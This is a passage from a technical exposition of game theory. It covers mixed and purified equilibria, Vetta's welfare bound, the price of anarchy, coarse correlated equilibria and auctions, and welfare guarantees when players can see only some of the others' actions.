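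Private signals can also give the perceived game of the ring a pure equilibrium. If each player has an independent signal and chooses A when it is in the lower half of its range, the next player in the ring faces even odds and perceives no gain from switching. This purification makes the players' strategies definite, but the outcome is no more predictable than in the mixed equilibrium, and all three players still end up on the same resource one time in four.

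### Does purification explain why players mix?

Hosoya and Yu note that people almost never seem to use a randomising device, and that the parties to a dispute are unlikely to accept a mediator's proposal that requires one. On Harsanyi's account, players don't need such a device, because a mixed strategy describes what others can predict about a player who chooses for definite private reasons.

Purification gives more definite predictions than treating a mixed strategy only as a belief, because it also predicts how often players will choose each action. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, object that the belief interpretation predicts only that each player will choose some best response, which may be any action in their mixed strategy or one outside it.

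The private reasons may be fictitious, however. Osborne and Rubinstein make three criticisms of the idea that behaviour depends on private information that doesn't affect payoffs. People usually give reasons for their choices, so it is hard to accept that deliberate choices depend on irrelevant factors. The resulting behaviour is also fragile. If a manager's decisions depend on what they had for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could upset the equilibrium. Finally, anyone who applies this interpretation should specify the private information and show that it is rich enough, but few do.

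The first criticism applies to Radner and Rosenthal's signals more than to Harsanyi's shocks, which give players a real reason to prefer one action. Harsanyi's version is also less fragile, because if the distribution of small shocks changes and the players know it, their cutoffs adjust and how often they play each action stays close to the mixed equilibrium.

The third criticism, which applies to both, is that Harsanyi's theorem requires shocks that are independent between players, while real influences on payoffs, such as the weather, often affect everyone at once. If the players are machines, a designer can program such shocks into them, but that amounts to giving each machine a randomising device.

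*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, by Philip Reny and Arthur Robson, offers a different private reason for mixing in two-player games, which is that players may fear the opponent will find out their strategy. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads loses if the opponent discovers this, while one who tosses a coin still has an expected payoff of 0. Each player's private information is how likely they think discovery is. Reny and Robson show that, for almost all games, any regular equilibrium has an approximation in which nearly every player strictly prefers what they do. In this account, some players may deliberately randomise as protection against discovery.

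## What welfare does a mixed equilibrium guarantee when everyone is visible?

In a valid utility game whose welfare function never falls when players add actions, expected welfare at any pure or mixed equilibrium is at least half the best possible, however many players there are. This bound applies to the average, so a single outcome of a mixed equilibrium can fall below it. Games that don't meet Vetta's conditions may have no guarantee at all.

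### The worst equilibrium and the best one

The price of anarchy of a game is the welfare at its worst equilibrium divided by the best possible welfare. For a class of games, it is the lowest value for any game in the class. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the idea in 1999 in *Worst-case Equilibria* as the "coordination ratio". The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. At a mixed equilibrium, welfare means expected welfare.

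In the original rescue game, the best possible welfare is 5. Both pure equilibria reach it, but the mixed equilibrium has an expected welfare of 3.8. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 if we count only pure equilibria and 3.8/5 = 0.76 if we count mixed ones too. The price of stability is 1 in both cases. Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, so including mixed equilibria can never raise the price of anarchy or lower the price of stability.

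When players receive their marginal contributions, the profile with the highest welfare is a pure equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. Under other utilities, that profile may not be an equilibrium. In the equal-share rescue game with five people in the north, the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, has a welfare of 5, while the maximum is 7. The price of stability and the price of anarchy are therefore both 5/7, or about 0.71.

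### Vetta's bound, line by line

Let o be a profile with the highest possible welfare, and let a be any other profile. As before, f(S) is the welfare that a set S of items produces, and W(a) is the value of f on the set of all items in the players' actions in a. Let Zᵢ be the set of items in a together with the items in the actions of players 1 to i in o, so Z₀ contains only the items in a.

The first four lines hold for every profile a, whether or not it is an equilibrium. They concern what each player would get by switching alone from aᵢ to oᵢ.

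| | Line | Property used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of Uᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ sum of [W(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(∅, a₋ᵢ)] | Each player gets at least their marginal contribution |
| 2 | ≥ sum of [f(Zᵢ) − f(Zᵢ₋₁)] | Submodularity: oᵢ adds no more to the larger set Zᵢ₋₁ than to the others' actions |
| 3 | = f(Zₙ) − W(a) | All the terms in between cancel |
| 4 | ≥ W(o) − W(a) | Welfare is non-decreasing, and Zₙ contains everything in o |

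Now let the players draw a from their equilibrium strategies, and write E for the average over these draws.

| | Line | Property used |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | E[W(a)] ≥ sum of E[Uᵢ(a)] | Utilities together do not exceed welfare |
| 6 | ≥ sum of E[Uᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] | Equilibrium: player i can't gain by switching to oᵢ |
| 7 | ≥ W(o) − E[W(a)] | Lines 1 to 4, averaged over the draws |

Adding E[W(a)] to both ends gives the bound 2E[W(a)] ≥ W(o). A pure equilibrium is the special case where every draw of a is the same.

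In the mixed equilibrium of the rescue game, expected welfare is 3.8 and the teams' expected utilities add up to 2.4. If each team switched to its part of the best split while the other kept its equilibrium strategy, their expected utilities from these separate switches would also add up to 2.4. By line 7, this total must be at least 5 − 3.8 = 1.2. The inequalities in the proof are loose here, which is why the equilibrium achieves much more than half of the best possible welfare of 5.

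In other games the guarantee is tight. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives an example with two items, which we can treat as sites worth 1 each. Player 1 must choose site 1 or site 2, while player 2 can choose site 1 or stay at home. Each player receives their marginal contribution to welfare. It is an equilibrium for player 1 to choose site 1 and player 2 to stay at home, because player 1 would add 1 at either site and player 2 would add nothing by going to site 1. Welfare is then 1, but it would be 2 if player 1 chose site 2 and player 2 chose site 1.

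The paper shows that the bad profile remains an equilibrium even when the players give some weight to total welfare, because neither can raise welfare alone. The example also doesn't depend on ties. If site 1 is worth 1.01 and player 2 has a private site worth 0.01 instead of the option to stay at home, either player would lose by switching alone from the bad equilibrium. Welfare there is 1.02, while the best possible is 2.01.

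The bound is better when returns diminish less sharply. *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (2016) restates a version of Vetta's theorem that guarantees at least 1/(1 + c) of the best welfare. The curvature c is the largest share of its stand-alone value that any item can lose when it joins all the others. For two vehicles that each have a one-half chance of eliminating a target, the second adds half as much as the first, so c is 1/2 and the guarantee is 2/3. In the two-site example, an item can lose all its value, so c is 1 and the guarantee is 1/2.

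If extra items can lower welfare, line 4 may fail. Vetta's general bound then includes a correction for each player, equal to the change in welfare from adding their equilibrium action to everyone else's equilibrium actions and all of o. The guarantee is weaker when these corrections are negative.

### Why the proof covers mixing

The proof uses the equilibrium condition only in line 6, where each player considers playing oᵢ for certain. This action doesn't depend on what the others do, so a player could choose it without knowing anyone's random draw. Lines 1 to 4 hold for each possible draw, and therefore also on average.

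Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, turns this into a general method. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for all profiles a and o,

the sum of Uᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(o) − μW(a).

If utilities also add up to no more than welfare, the same argument shows that every equilibrium achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best welfare. Lines 1 to 4 show that valid utility games with non-decreasing welfare are (1, 1)-smooth, so their equilibria achieve at least 1/2 of the best welfare.

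This is why a welfare bound can hold for a class of games that don't all have pure equilibria. The coin game has none, but every draw from its mixed equilibrium gives the highest possible welfare of 1. A slightly weaker bound holds when players make small mistakes. If each player gets at least 1 − ε times what any switch would give them, expected welfare is at least (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) of the best possible. For ε = 0.1, that is about 47%.

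Some games with good pure equilibria are not smooth. In Roughgarden's example, players build a network by choosing whom to connect to, and all of them incur an infinite cost if the network splits apart. If one player switches to their part of the best network while the others stay put, the network may split. The proofs of the known bounds for pure equilibria avoid this by comparing each player's choice with one that depends on what the others are doing. Such proofs don't automatically carry over to mixed equilibria.

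### Coarse correlated equilibria

The proof does not require the players to randomise independently. Line 6 therefore also applies to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. For example, one coin toss could decide which of two rescue teams goes north and which goes south.

Roughgarden gives an example with four players and six machines, where each player on a machine with x users has a cost of x. In a pure equilibrium, all four use different machines and each has a cost of 1. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which every player chooses a machine at random and has an expected cost of 1.5.

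The machines are now numbered from 1 to 6, and a coin toss selects either the odd or the even ones. Two players, chosen at random, share one of the selected machines, and the other two get one each. The average cost is again 1.5. A player who commits to machine 1 in advance has a cost of 1 if the others are on even machines. If they are on odd machines, there is on average one other player on machine 1, so the average cost is 2. Over both coin outcomes the average is 1.5, so committing gains nothing.

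This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but players could do better by waiting for their instructions before deciding whether to deviate. A player sent to machine 1 knows that the even machines are free and could move to one at a cost of 1. A correlated equilibrium is stricter because it also rules out such gains. Every mixed equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated one.

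Vetta's guarantee of half the optimal welfare therefore holds for all three kinds of equilibrium. In the original rescue game, every coarse correlated equilibrium has an expected welfare of at least 3.8, the mixed equilibrium's value. The extension matters partly because players who follow certain simple learning rules approach coarse correlated equilibria, even if they never reach a mixed one.

Nadav and Roughgarden show in *The Limits of Smoothness* that the bound also covers distributions where line 6 fails for some players but holds when summed over all players. Covering these extra distributions can make the bound weaker than necessary for coarse correlated equilibria. In their example with two jobs and two machines, smoothness shows that the total cost is at most 1.78 times the lowest possible. Giving each player's condition a separate weight lowers this bound to 1.63.

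### When players have private information

Fujii extends Vetta's bound to Bayesian games with submodular welfare, where each player's type determines which actions they can choose. Vetta's conditions must hold for every combination of types. The best profile may depend on all the types, but each player knows only their own, so a player may not know which oᵢ to switch to.

If types are independent, a player can draw types for the others from the known distribution and play their own part of the best profile for those types and their own. On average, this amounts to comparing the actual actions with the best profile for a fresh, unrelated draw of types. Lines 1 to 4 apply to that comparison, so every Bayesian equilibrium still has at least half the best expected welfare. In *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, Roughgarden (2014) had proved an extension of this kind for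 smooth games with independent types, and noted that there is no general one for correlated types.

With correlated types, the guarantee for n players can fall to the order of 1/√n. In Fujii's example with 100 players, each player sees a list of ten numbers. The lists are identical except at one position, where every player has a different number. Each player chooses a position and covers an item labelled with that position and their number there. If everyone chose the position where their numbers differ, they would cover 100 items, but nobody can tell from their own list which position that is. Whatever plans the players follow, each chooses it at most one time in ten on average, so it adds at most ten items to expected welfare. The other nine positions add at most one item each, so expected welfare is at most 19.

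The players would do no better here by all obeying a central planner who had to write their plans in advance. Fujii proves that a Bayesian equilibrium always achieves at least half the welfare of the best such plans, even when types are correlated. The much lower ratio arises because the usual benchmark is the best outcome achievable using everyone's private information.

A mediator who knows all the types can push welfare below half the optimum even when types are independent. In another of Fujii's games, half of the players are stuck with one random item each, and the rest may choose any item and have priority in claiming its value. The mediator sends each priority player to an item that another player already covers. The priority players have no reason to disobey, because they learn only that the item is taken, which doesn't affect their own payoff. In large games, welfare is then about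 44% of the optimum.

### How bad a single draw can be

Two rescue teams that follow their mixed equilibrium both go south 16% of the time, and then they save only two of a possible five people. If three teams choose among three equally valuable sites and each receives its marginal contribution as its payoff, choosing at random is an equilibrium. The teams then cover 2.11 sites on average, but they all go to the same site one time in nine.

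The average does limit how often very bad draws occur. Since no draw can exceed the best possible welfare, an average of at least half of it means that at least a third of draws reach a quarter of it. If fewer did, the average would fall below half even if those draws were all perfect. That may be enough for machines that repeat a task thousands of times, but it is a weak guarantee for a single rescue.

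### When mixing is worse than every pure equilibrium

In the game with three teams and three sites, every pure equilibrium covers all the sites, because a team that shares a site would rather move to an empty one. Random choice therefore yields almost 30% less welfare than any pure equilibrium. With ten teams and ten sites, the loss is about 35%, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as the numbers of teams and sites grow together.

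Without Vetta's conditions, a mixed equilibrium can lose almost all the welfare of a pure one. Suppose two players each choose one of m options, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The players match in every pure equilibrium, so each gets 1. If both choose uniformly at random, each has a 1/m chance of matching whichever option they pick, so this is also an equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 1/m each. With 100 options, the players expect 1% of what they would get at any pure equilibrium, and no positive lower bound on this fraction holds for every m.

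If welfare is the sum of the payoffs, this game breaks the first two of Vetta's conditions. The first player to choose an option adds nothing to welfare and the second adds 2, so returns increase instead of diminishing. When the players match, each one's marginal contribution is 2, but each gets only 1. A player gains little by switching to their part of the best profile, say option 1, when the other player is unlikely to choose it. In a valid utility game, a player who switches gets at least what the switch adds to welfare, and submodularity limits how much of that addition can depend on the others switching too.

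The worst cases for pure and mixed equilibria can still be the same across a whole class of games. In valid utility games with non-decreasing welfare, both are exactly 1/2, because the two-site example reaches 1/2 at a pure equilibrium and the proof of the bound also covers mixed equilibria. The worst cases differ when players each choose one of several parallel roads with costs of the form αx + β. Roughgarden reports that total cost at a pure equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible, while some mixed equilibria exceed that ratio.

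### First-price auctions

The same difference appears when a seller auctions several items at once. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder for an item wins it and pays their own bid. Suppose each bidder wants only one item, and everyone knows how much each bidder values each item. Welfare is the total value of the items to the bidders who win them, without subtracting what they pay the seller.

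Sushil Bikhchandani showed in 1999 that every pure equilibrium of this game has the highest possible welfare. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives a short proof. Each bidder could bid just above the current price of the item they get in the best allocation, and nothing on the rest. They would win that item and keep its value minus the price. In equilibrium, nobody can gain this way, so the bidders' payoffs add up to at least the best possible welfare minus the total of the prices. These payoffs also add up to actual welfare minus what the bidders pay. The prices and payments cancel, so actual welfare is at least the best possible.

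Mixed equilibria can be inefficient. In an example from Roughgarden and colleagues, two bidders value either of two items at 1, and each may bid on only one. In the mixed equilibrium, each picks an item at random and draws a bid between 0 and 1/2, which is at most x with probability x/(1 − x). A bidder who bids x wins if the other chose the other item or bid less, which has probability

1/2 + (1/2) × x/(1 − x) = 1/(2(1 − x)).

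Multiplying the probability of winning by the gain of 1 − x gives an expected payoff of 1/2 for every bid in the range. A bid above the range wins no more often and costs more. Half the time, both bidders choose the same item and the other goes unsold, so expected welfare is 1.5 out of a possible 2.

The proof for pure equilibria fails because a bidder can't choose a bid "just above the current price" when that price depends on the other player's random draw, which the bidder doesn't know. If a bidder could see the other's bid first, they could win a given item for about 0.15 on average and keep about 0.85. Without seeing it, they must bid 1/2 to be sure of winning, which leaves them with 1/2, the same amount they already expect. The equilibrium condition rules out gains only from bids that a player can choose without knowing the draw.

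We can repair the proof with a bid that doesn't depend on the others' bids. Suppose each bidder considers bidding v/2 on the item they receive in the best allocation, where v is their value for the item and p is its price in the equilibrium. If they win, they keep v/2. If they lose, they get 0 and p must be at least v/2. Either way, they get at least v/2 − p. Averaging over the draws and summing over the bidders shows that expected welfare is at least half the best possible.

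A carefully chosen random bid improves this bound to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The two-bidder example shows that the bound can't be much better. With n bidders and n items, welfare in that example approaches 1 − 1/e of the best possible as n grows, as it does for rescue teams that choose their sites at random. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (2013) constructs mixed equilibria whose welfare comes arbitrarily close to the same limit when bidders want several items and value them with diminishing returns.

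### Pareto efficiency and fairness

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. The mixed equilibrium of the rescue game is not Pareto efficient, because each team expects 1.2 from it, while either pure equilibrium gives one team 3 and the other 2. The mixed equilibrium treats the teams equally, but so would a shared coin toss between the two pure equilibria, which would give each an expected payoff of 2.5.

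*Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) cites a 1986 result by Pradeep Dubey that, in almost every game, an equilibrium is Pareto inefficient if every player mixes. Dubey compared equilibria with everything the players could do, including actions they would have no incentive to take.

Rudov and colleagues find that, in almost every game, any mixed equilibrium in which three or more players randomise has a lower total payoff than some correlated equilibrium. When each player has two actions, the reason can be seen by counting profiles. The correlated equilibria form a solid shape with flat faces, and the highest total is almost always at a single corner. With n players, a corner gives positive probability to at most 2n + 1 profiles, whereas an equilibrium in which all n players mix gives positive probability to all 2ⁿ. For three players, that is at most seven profiles at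 a corner and eight in the mixed equilibrium, so the mixed equilibrium can't be that corner. Making every player better off at once is harder and requires more of them to be mixing.

There are exceptions, such as matching pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015) show that such exceptions are rare. They consider two-player equilibria in which both players use all their actions and can't both gain by changing strategy together. If a game has such an equilibrium, plotting one player's payoffs against the other's puts every outcome on one straight line, along which the players never both gain. Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of producing such a game.

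High welfare doesn't ensure fairness either. In a variant of the coin game, each player names a number from 1 to 10 instead of showing a face. If both name a number, player 2 wins the unit of welfare when the numbers match, and player 1 wins it otherwise. This is still a valid utility game without a pure equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses all ten numbers with equal probability. Welfare is always 1, the highest possible, but player 1's expected payoff is 0.9 and player 2's is 0.1.

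## How much of the welfare guarantee survives when actions are hidden?

If players see all of each other's actions, every equilibrium of a valid utility game has at least half the best possible welfare. When some actions are hidden and the players fall into t groups, each sharing a different view of the game, the guarantee is 1/(1 + t) in general. Well-chosen utilities can keep the guarantee higher, and in some games hiding actions improves the worst equilibrium.

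Players treat anyone they can't see as absent, but welfare depends on what everyone actually does. The guarantee weakens because players ignore those they can't see, rather than because they are uncertain. In Fujii's Bayesian games with independent types, players are uncertain but take into account what others may do, and the guarantee stays at 1/2.

### Blind and isolated players

In 2020, Grimsman and colleagues considered valid utility games in which k players are blind or isolated and the rest see everyone except the isolated players. They proved that every pure equilibrium achieves at least 1/(2 + k) of the best possible welfare. One blind or isolated player lowers the guarantee from 1/2 to 1/3, and eight lower it to 1/10.

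The proof adapts Vetta's. Let a be a pure equilibrium and o a profile with the highest welfare. By submodularity, W(o) is at most W(a) plus the sum of the welfare gains from adding each player's action in o to the actions that player sees. For the players who are neither blind nor isolated, these gains total at most W(a), as they do with full view.

A player who sees nobody values each action at the welfare it would produce alone, because Vetta's conditions allow no other utility when only one player is present. In equilibrium, this player's action produces at least as much welfare alone as their action in o would, so their action in o adds at most W(a). The total is therefore at most (2 + k)W(a).

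Equal shares can bring welfare close to this limit. Suppose one blind player and 100 others can all go to a shared site worth 1. The blind player also has a private site worth 0.99, and each of the others has one worth 0.0099. The blind player goes to the shared site, and so does everyone else, because even a 1/101 share is worth slightly more than 0.0099. Welfare is 1, but it would be 2.97 if one of the others covered the shared site and everyone else used their private sites.

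For valid utilities in general, isolation is no worse for the guarantee than blindness. When utilities are marginal contributions, the guarantee rises to 1/(1 + k) if at least one of the k players is blind rather than isolated.

For example, suppose player 1 chooses between site 1, worth 1.01, and site 2, worth 1. Player 2 can go to site 1 or stay at home. Player 3 sees nobody, and chooses site 1 over a private site worth 1. If player 3 is isolated, then in one equilibrium player 1 also goes to site 1 and player 2 stays at home. Welfare is then 1.01, out of a possible 3.01. If player 3 is only blind, player 1 sees that site 1 is taken and goes to site 2, which raises welfare to 2.01.

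These formulas need a correction when almost no player can see the others' actions. If no player sees any other, each player's action is worth at least as much on its own as that player's action in o. The standalone values of the n actions therefore add up to at least W(o), so welfare is at least 1/n of the best possible.

The 2020 paper also gives a guarantee of 1/n when all but one of the players are blind or isolated. This guarantee is correct if those players are all isolated, because the remaining player then has nobody to see. If one of them is blind, it is too high for general valid utilities, as a two-player game shows.

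Let site A be worth 1.1, and sites B and C be worth 1 each. Player 2 is blind and chooses A over C. Player 1 sees player 2's choice and can cover either A alone or both A and B. When player 2 is at A, Vetta's conditions allow a designer to give player 1 a payoff of 1.1 for covering A alone, but only their marginal contribution of 1 for covering both. Player 1 then covers A alone, and welfare is 1.1 out of a possible 3.1. As the values of the sites approach one another, the ratio approaches 1/3, or 1/(n + 1), rather than 1/2.

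All of these are worst cases, and welfare in a particular game may be much higher. In the five-player game with a shared site, making players 3, 4 and 5 blind leaves at least 75% of the best welfare, and isolating them leaves at least 60%. The guarantees for marginal contributions are only 25% and 20%.

### Information groups

In 2022, Grimsman and colleagues extended the analysis to every observation graph, including those in which players see some of the others but not all. They divided the players into information groups, whose members all see one another and see the same players outside the group. With t groups, valid utilities guarantee exactly 1/(1 + t) of the optimal welfare at pure equilibria, provided the graph has at least one arrow. The table applies this formula to four players.

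| Observation graph | Arrows | Information groups | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | 12 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Player 2 can't see player 1 | 11 | 2 | 1/3 |
| In addition, player 1 can't see player 3, and player 3 can't see player 4 | 9 | 4 | 1/5 |
| Two separate pairs | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Nobody sees anyone | 0 | 4 | 1/4 |

The number of arrows poorly predicts the guarantee. Removing three arrows lowers the guarantee more here than removing eight, because it gives all four players different views. With n players, an attacker can make every view different by hiding a different player from each of n − 1 players. For 100 players, removing 99 of the 9,900 arrows lowers the guarantee from 1/2 to 1/101.

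To see why different views matter, suppose all four players are at a site worth 1, and each could cover another site worth 1 instead. If they share one view, their utilities total at most 1, so they can't all be content to stay. With four different views, that limit applies to each view separately, so the designer's rule can give the full value of 1 to a different player in each view, and all four will stay.

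### Consistent utilities

Such a rule is hard to justify, and requiring utilities to be consistent limits how much of the welfare guarantee is lost. Grimsman and colleagues call a utility consistent if a player's payoff from an action never rises when the player sees more of the others' actions. Marginal contributions have this property, and so do equal shares when returns are diminishing.

In the graph with three missing arrows, player 2 sees players 3 and 4, and player 3 sees players 1 and 2. Suppose players 2 and 3 each receive the whole contested unit in their own view. Under a consistent rule, each would still have to receive it if only these two players were present. Their shares would then total 2 units, but welfare is only 1, which breaks Vetta's third condition.

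The bound for consistent utilities depends on cliques, meaning sets of players who all see one another. Hiding everyone outside a clique can't lower its members' utilities, and with the outsiders hidden, those utilities add up to at most the welfare the clique produces. So if c cliques cover all the players, the guarantee is at least 1/(1 + c). In the graph with three missing arrows, players 1 and 4 form one clique and players 2 and 3 form another, so the guarantee is at least 1/3 instead of 1/5.

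Counting cliques fractionally can improve the bound. Suppose five players stand in a circle and each sees both neighbours. Covering them takes three whole cliques, which guarantees at least 1/4, or 0.25. But if we give each of the five neighbouring pairs a weight of 1/2, every player belongs to two pairs and so gets a total weight of 1. The five weights add up to 2.5, which raises the bound to 1/3.5, or about 0.29.

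Grimsman and colleagues prove that no choice of utilities, valid or not, can guarantee more than 1/α, where α is the size of the largest set of players with no arrows between them.

For example, suppose α players who can't see one another each choose between a shared site and a private one, and all the sites are worth 1. The sites differ only in their labels, so for any rule the designer picks, some labeling makes everyone willing to go to the shared site. Welfare is then 1, but it would be α if they all used their private sites.

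These limits can be far apart. Suppose the players stand in a line and each sees everyone ahead. Every pair is linked, so α is 1 and the upper limit rules nothing out. No link is two-way, so the bound for consistent utilities is only 1/(n + 1). Grimsman and colleagues cite work by Gharesifard and Smith showing that marginal contributions guarantee 1/2 on this graph.

### Coverage games

Singh and Brown find sharper limits for coverage welfare, where a site produces its full value if at least one player is there. When every player sees all the others, the best known rule guarantees 1 − 1/e of the best welfare, or about 63%. They prove that if even one arrow is missing, no utility rule based on the number of visible players at each site can guarantee more than 1/2.

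Suppose player 1 can't see player 2, who can only choose site 1. Player 1 can choose site 1, worth 1.01, or site 2, worth 1. Both sites look empty to player 1, so player 1 chooses site 1 under any rule that rewards covering an empty site in proportion to its value. Welfare is then 1.01, but it would be 2.01 if player 1 chose site 2.

If at least one player in every pair sees the other, marginal contributions still guarantee 1/2, no matter how many links are one-way. This result applies to both the line of players and the three-player ring.

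If k players are blind or isolated and at least one player is neither, no rule can guarantee more than 1/(1 + k) of the best possible welfare. Marginal contributions reach this limit if at least one of the k players is blind. With one blind player, one isolated player and two normal ones, the best possible guarantee is 1/3. A small game confirms this figure, although the paper's introduction gives 1/2 for this case. In the game, the blind and isolated players each choose between a shared site worth 1.01 and a private site worth 1, while the normal players can use only the shared site. All four choose the shared site, so welfare is 1.01 out of a possible 3.01.

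When players see only the actions of their own teammates, the welfare guarantee depends on the number of teams rather than the number of players. With ten teams, the marginal contribution rule guarantees at least 1/11 of the best possible welfare, and no rule can guarantee more than 1/10.

Hiding actions does less harm when extra players at a site still add value. Suppose j players at a site produce j^0.75 times its value. If 15 blind players all choose the same site, they produce about 7.6 times its value, but they would produce 15 times that value if they spread out over equally valuable sites. Crowding onto one site like this is the worst case for blind players who go wherever the value is highest, so their guarantee is about 51%. With coverage welfare, where extra players add nothing, it would be 1/15, or about 7%.

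Singh and Brown also computed guarantees for such welfare functions when some players are blind or isolated. Rules designed for players who all see each other's actions still came close to the best possible guarantee, so a designer may not need to predict which links will fail.

### Increasing returns

Singh and Brown prove that the observation graph does not affect the best possible guarantee when returns increase. Suppose j players at a site produce w(j) times its value, where w(1) = 1 and each extra player adds at least as much as the one before. The best possible guarantee for n players is then n/w(n). If w(j) = j², for example, the guarantee for four players is 4/16, or 1/4.

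Seeing everyone's actions doesn't help because players can get stuck before any of them share a site. Suppose four players are at four separate sites worth 1 each, which gives a welfare of 4. If they all moved to a fifth site worth 1, welfare would be 16. But the first player to move there would still be alone at a site worth 1, so a rule based on the site's value and the number of players there gives them no reason to move.

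The communication-denied rule, under which players value each site at its full worth and ignore one another, achieves this guarantee. In equilibrium, each player chooses sites worth at least as much as the ones they would cover in the best profile. With increasing returns, j players at a site produce at least j times its value and at most j × w(n)/n times its value. Summed over the sites, equilibrium welfare is therefore at least n/w(n) of the best possible.

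Singh and Brown point out that this result also covers mixed equilibria. Players who ignore one another randomise only between options they value equally, so every draw from a mixed equilibrium is itself a pure equilibrium.

### From pure to mixed equilibria

Most of these results are proved only for pure equilibria, which may not exist when actions are hidden. In 2022, Grimsman and colleagues conjectured that their bounds extend to mixed equilibria. The following derivation, which is not taken from a published paper, shows that the bounds do extend.

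Let o again be a profile with the highest welfare. As in Vetta's full-view proof, the first lines hold for every profile a, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

| | Line | Property used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W(o) − W(a) ≤ sum of what each oᵢ adds to the actions player i sees | Welfare is non-decreasing and submodular |
| 2 | ≤ sum of Ũᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | Each player gets at least their marginal contribution |
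| 3 | In each group, the sum of Ũᵢ(a) ≤ W(a) | Utilities together do not exceed welfare |

For line 3, we take one information group and everyone its members see, and treat all other players as absent. The remaining players' utilities add up to at most the welfare they produce, which is at most W(a). No utility is negative, so the group's own utilities also add up to at most W(a).

The 2022 proof uses a tighter limit here, the welfare that the group would produce by itself, but that limit can fail. Suppose player 1 covers a site worth 1 and sees players 2 and 3 together at another site worth 1. Neither player 2 nor player 3 makes a marginal contribution, so valid utilities may give player 1 both units, although player 1 alone produces only one. The looser limit in line 3 leads to the same final bound.

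Now let the players draw a from their mixed strategies in an equilibrium of the perceived game, and average over the draws.

| | Line | Property used |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | W(o) − E[W(a)] ≤ sum of E[Ũᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] | Lines 1 and 2, averaged |
| 5 | ≤ sum of E[Ũᵢ(a)] | Equilibrium: no player perceives a gain from switching to oᵢ |
| 6 | ≤ t × E[W(a)] | Line 3, averaged and added up over the t groups |

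Expected welfare is therefore at least 1/(1 + t) of the best possible. As with full view, the bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria, in this case those of the perceived game. For consistent utilities, the same argument works with weighted cliques in place of the groups in line 3.

A similar change gives a better bound for coverage games with marginal contributions. If at least one player in every pair sees the other, at most one player at each site can believe they are alone there. Only that player perceives any utility from the site, so in every profile the perceived utilities add up to at most W(a). Line 6 then ends with E[W(a)] instead of t × E[W(a)], and every mixed equilibrium has at least half the best welfare.

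The argument also applies to the linear program with which Singh and Brown compute exact pure guarantees. The program handles any observation graph, as long as welfare and utilities depend only on how many players are at each site. For any rule with a positive guarantee, its solution consists of a number μ and a non-negative weight λᵢ for each player such that

W(o) + the sum of λᵢ[Ũᵢ(a) − Ũᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ μW(a) for all profiles a and o.

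At a mixed equilibrium, each bracket is zero or more on average, so expected welfare is at least W(o)/μ. The guarantee for pure equilibria is exactly 1/μ, so including mixed equilibria doesn't lower it.

### Games without a pure equilibrium

Extending the bounds to mixed equilibria matters most for games that have no pure equilibrium. For such a game, Singh and Brown define the ratio of worst equilibrium welfare to best welfare as 1, as if the players always reached the best outcome. A guarantee is the lowest ratio in a class of games, so a game with a ratio of 1 never affects it. The pure guarantee of 1/2 for the three-player ring's graph therefore gives no information about welfare in the ring game itself.

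In the ring's only equilibrium, each player in effect chooses a resource by tossing a fair coin, so all three choose the same one with probability 1/4. Welfare is 1 when they do and 2 otherwise. Expected welfare is (1/4) × 1 + (3/4) × 2 = 1.75, or 87.5% of the best possible. This is well above the mixed guarantee of 1/2, but welfare is only half the best possible whenever all three choose the same resource.

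Here, hiding actions lowers the price of stability from 1 to 0.875 because it removes the six pure equilibria, all of which have a welfare of 2. It doesn't create a new bad equilibrium, since the same coin tosses are also an equilibrium when players see all of the others' actions.

The result is similar if the resources have different values. If B is worth 2 and A is worth 1, each player chooses A with probability 1/3. All three choose A with probability 1/27 and B with probability 8/27, so expected welfare is 71/27, or about 2.63 out of a possible 3.

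Results for pure equilibria alone can also be misleading in sharing games. Deligkas and colleagues show that if each buyer can share with only one other player and a pure equilibrium exists, the best one has as few buyers as possible. But the three-player sharing ring has no pure equilibrium. If the good costs c, each player buys with probability 1 − c, which makes the next player indifferent between paying c and risking a loss of 1. Each player expects to lose c, for a total of 3c. Two buyers could supply everyone for 2c, so even the best equilibrium costs 50% more than necessary.

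### When ignorance helps

Hiding actions can also remove bad equilibria. In the original rescue game, hiding team 2's action from team 1 removes the mixed equilibrium, which has an expected welfare of 3.8, and leaves only one equilibrium, with a welfare of 5.

Collins and colleagues prove that, in their coverage games, welfare at the worst pure equilibrium is at least as high under the minimal graph for a strict equilibrium as when players see all the others' actions. This is because the strict equilibrium is the only pure equilibrium under that graph.

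In the five-player game with a shared site, the best equilibrium needs only three arrows, from player 1 to players 2, 3 and 4. Player 1 sees nobody and goes to the shared site, and those three players see this and stay at their own sites. Welfare is then 20, whereas with all 20 arrows it could be as low as 17.

Larger improvements are possible when players share costs. *When ignorance helps* (Flammini 2010) studies players who all want to receive the same broadcast through a network and split the cost of the links they use. When each of the n players sees all the others' actions, the worst equilibrium can cost n times the minimum.

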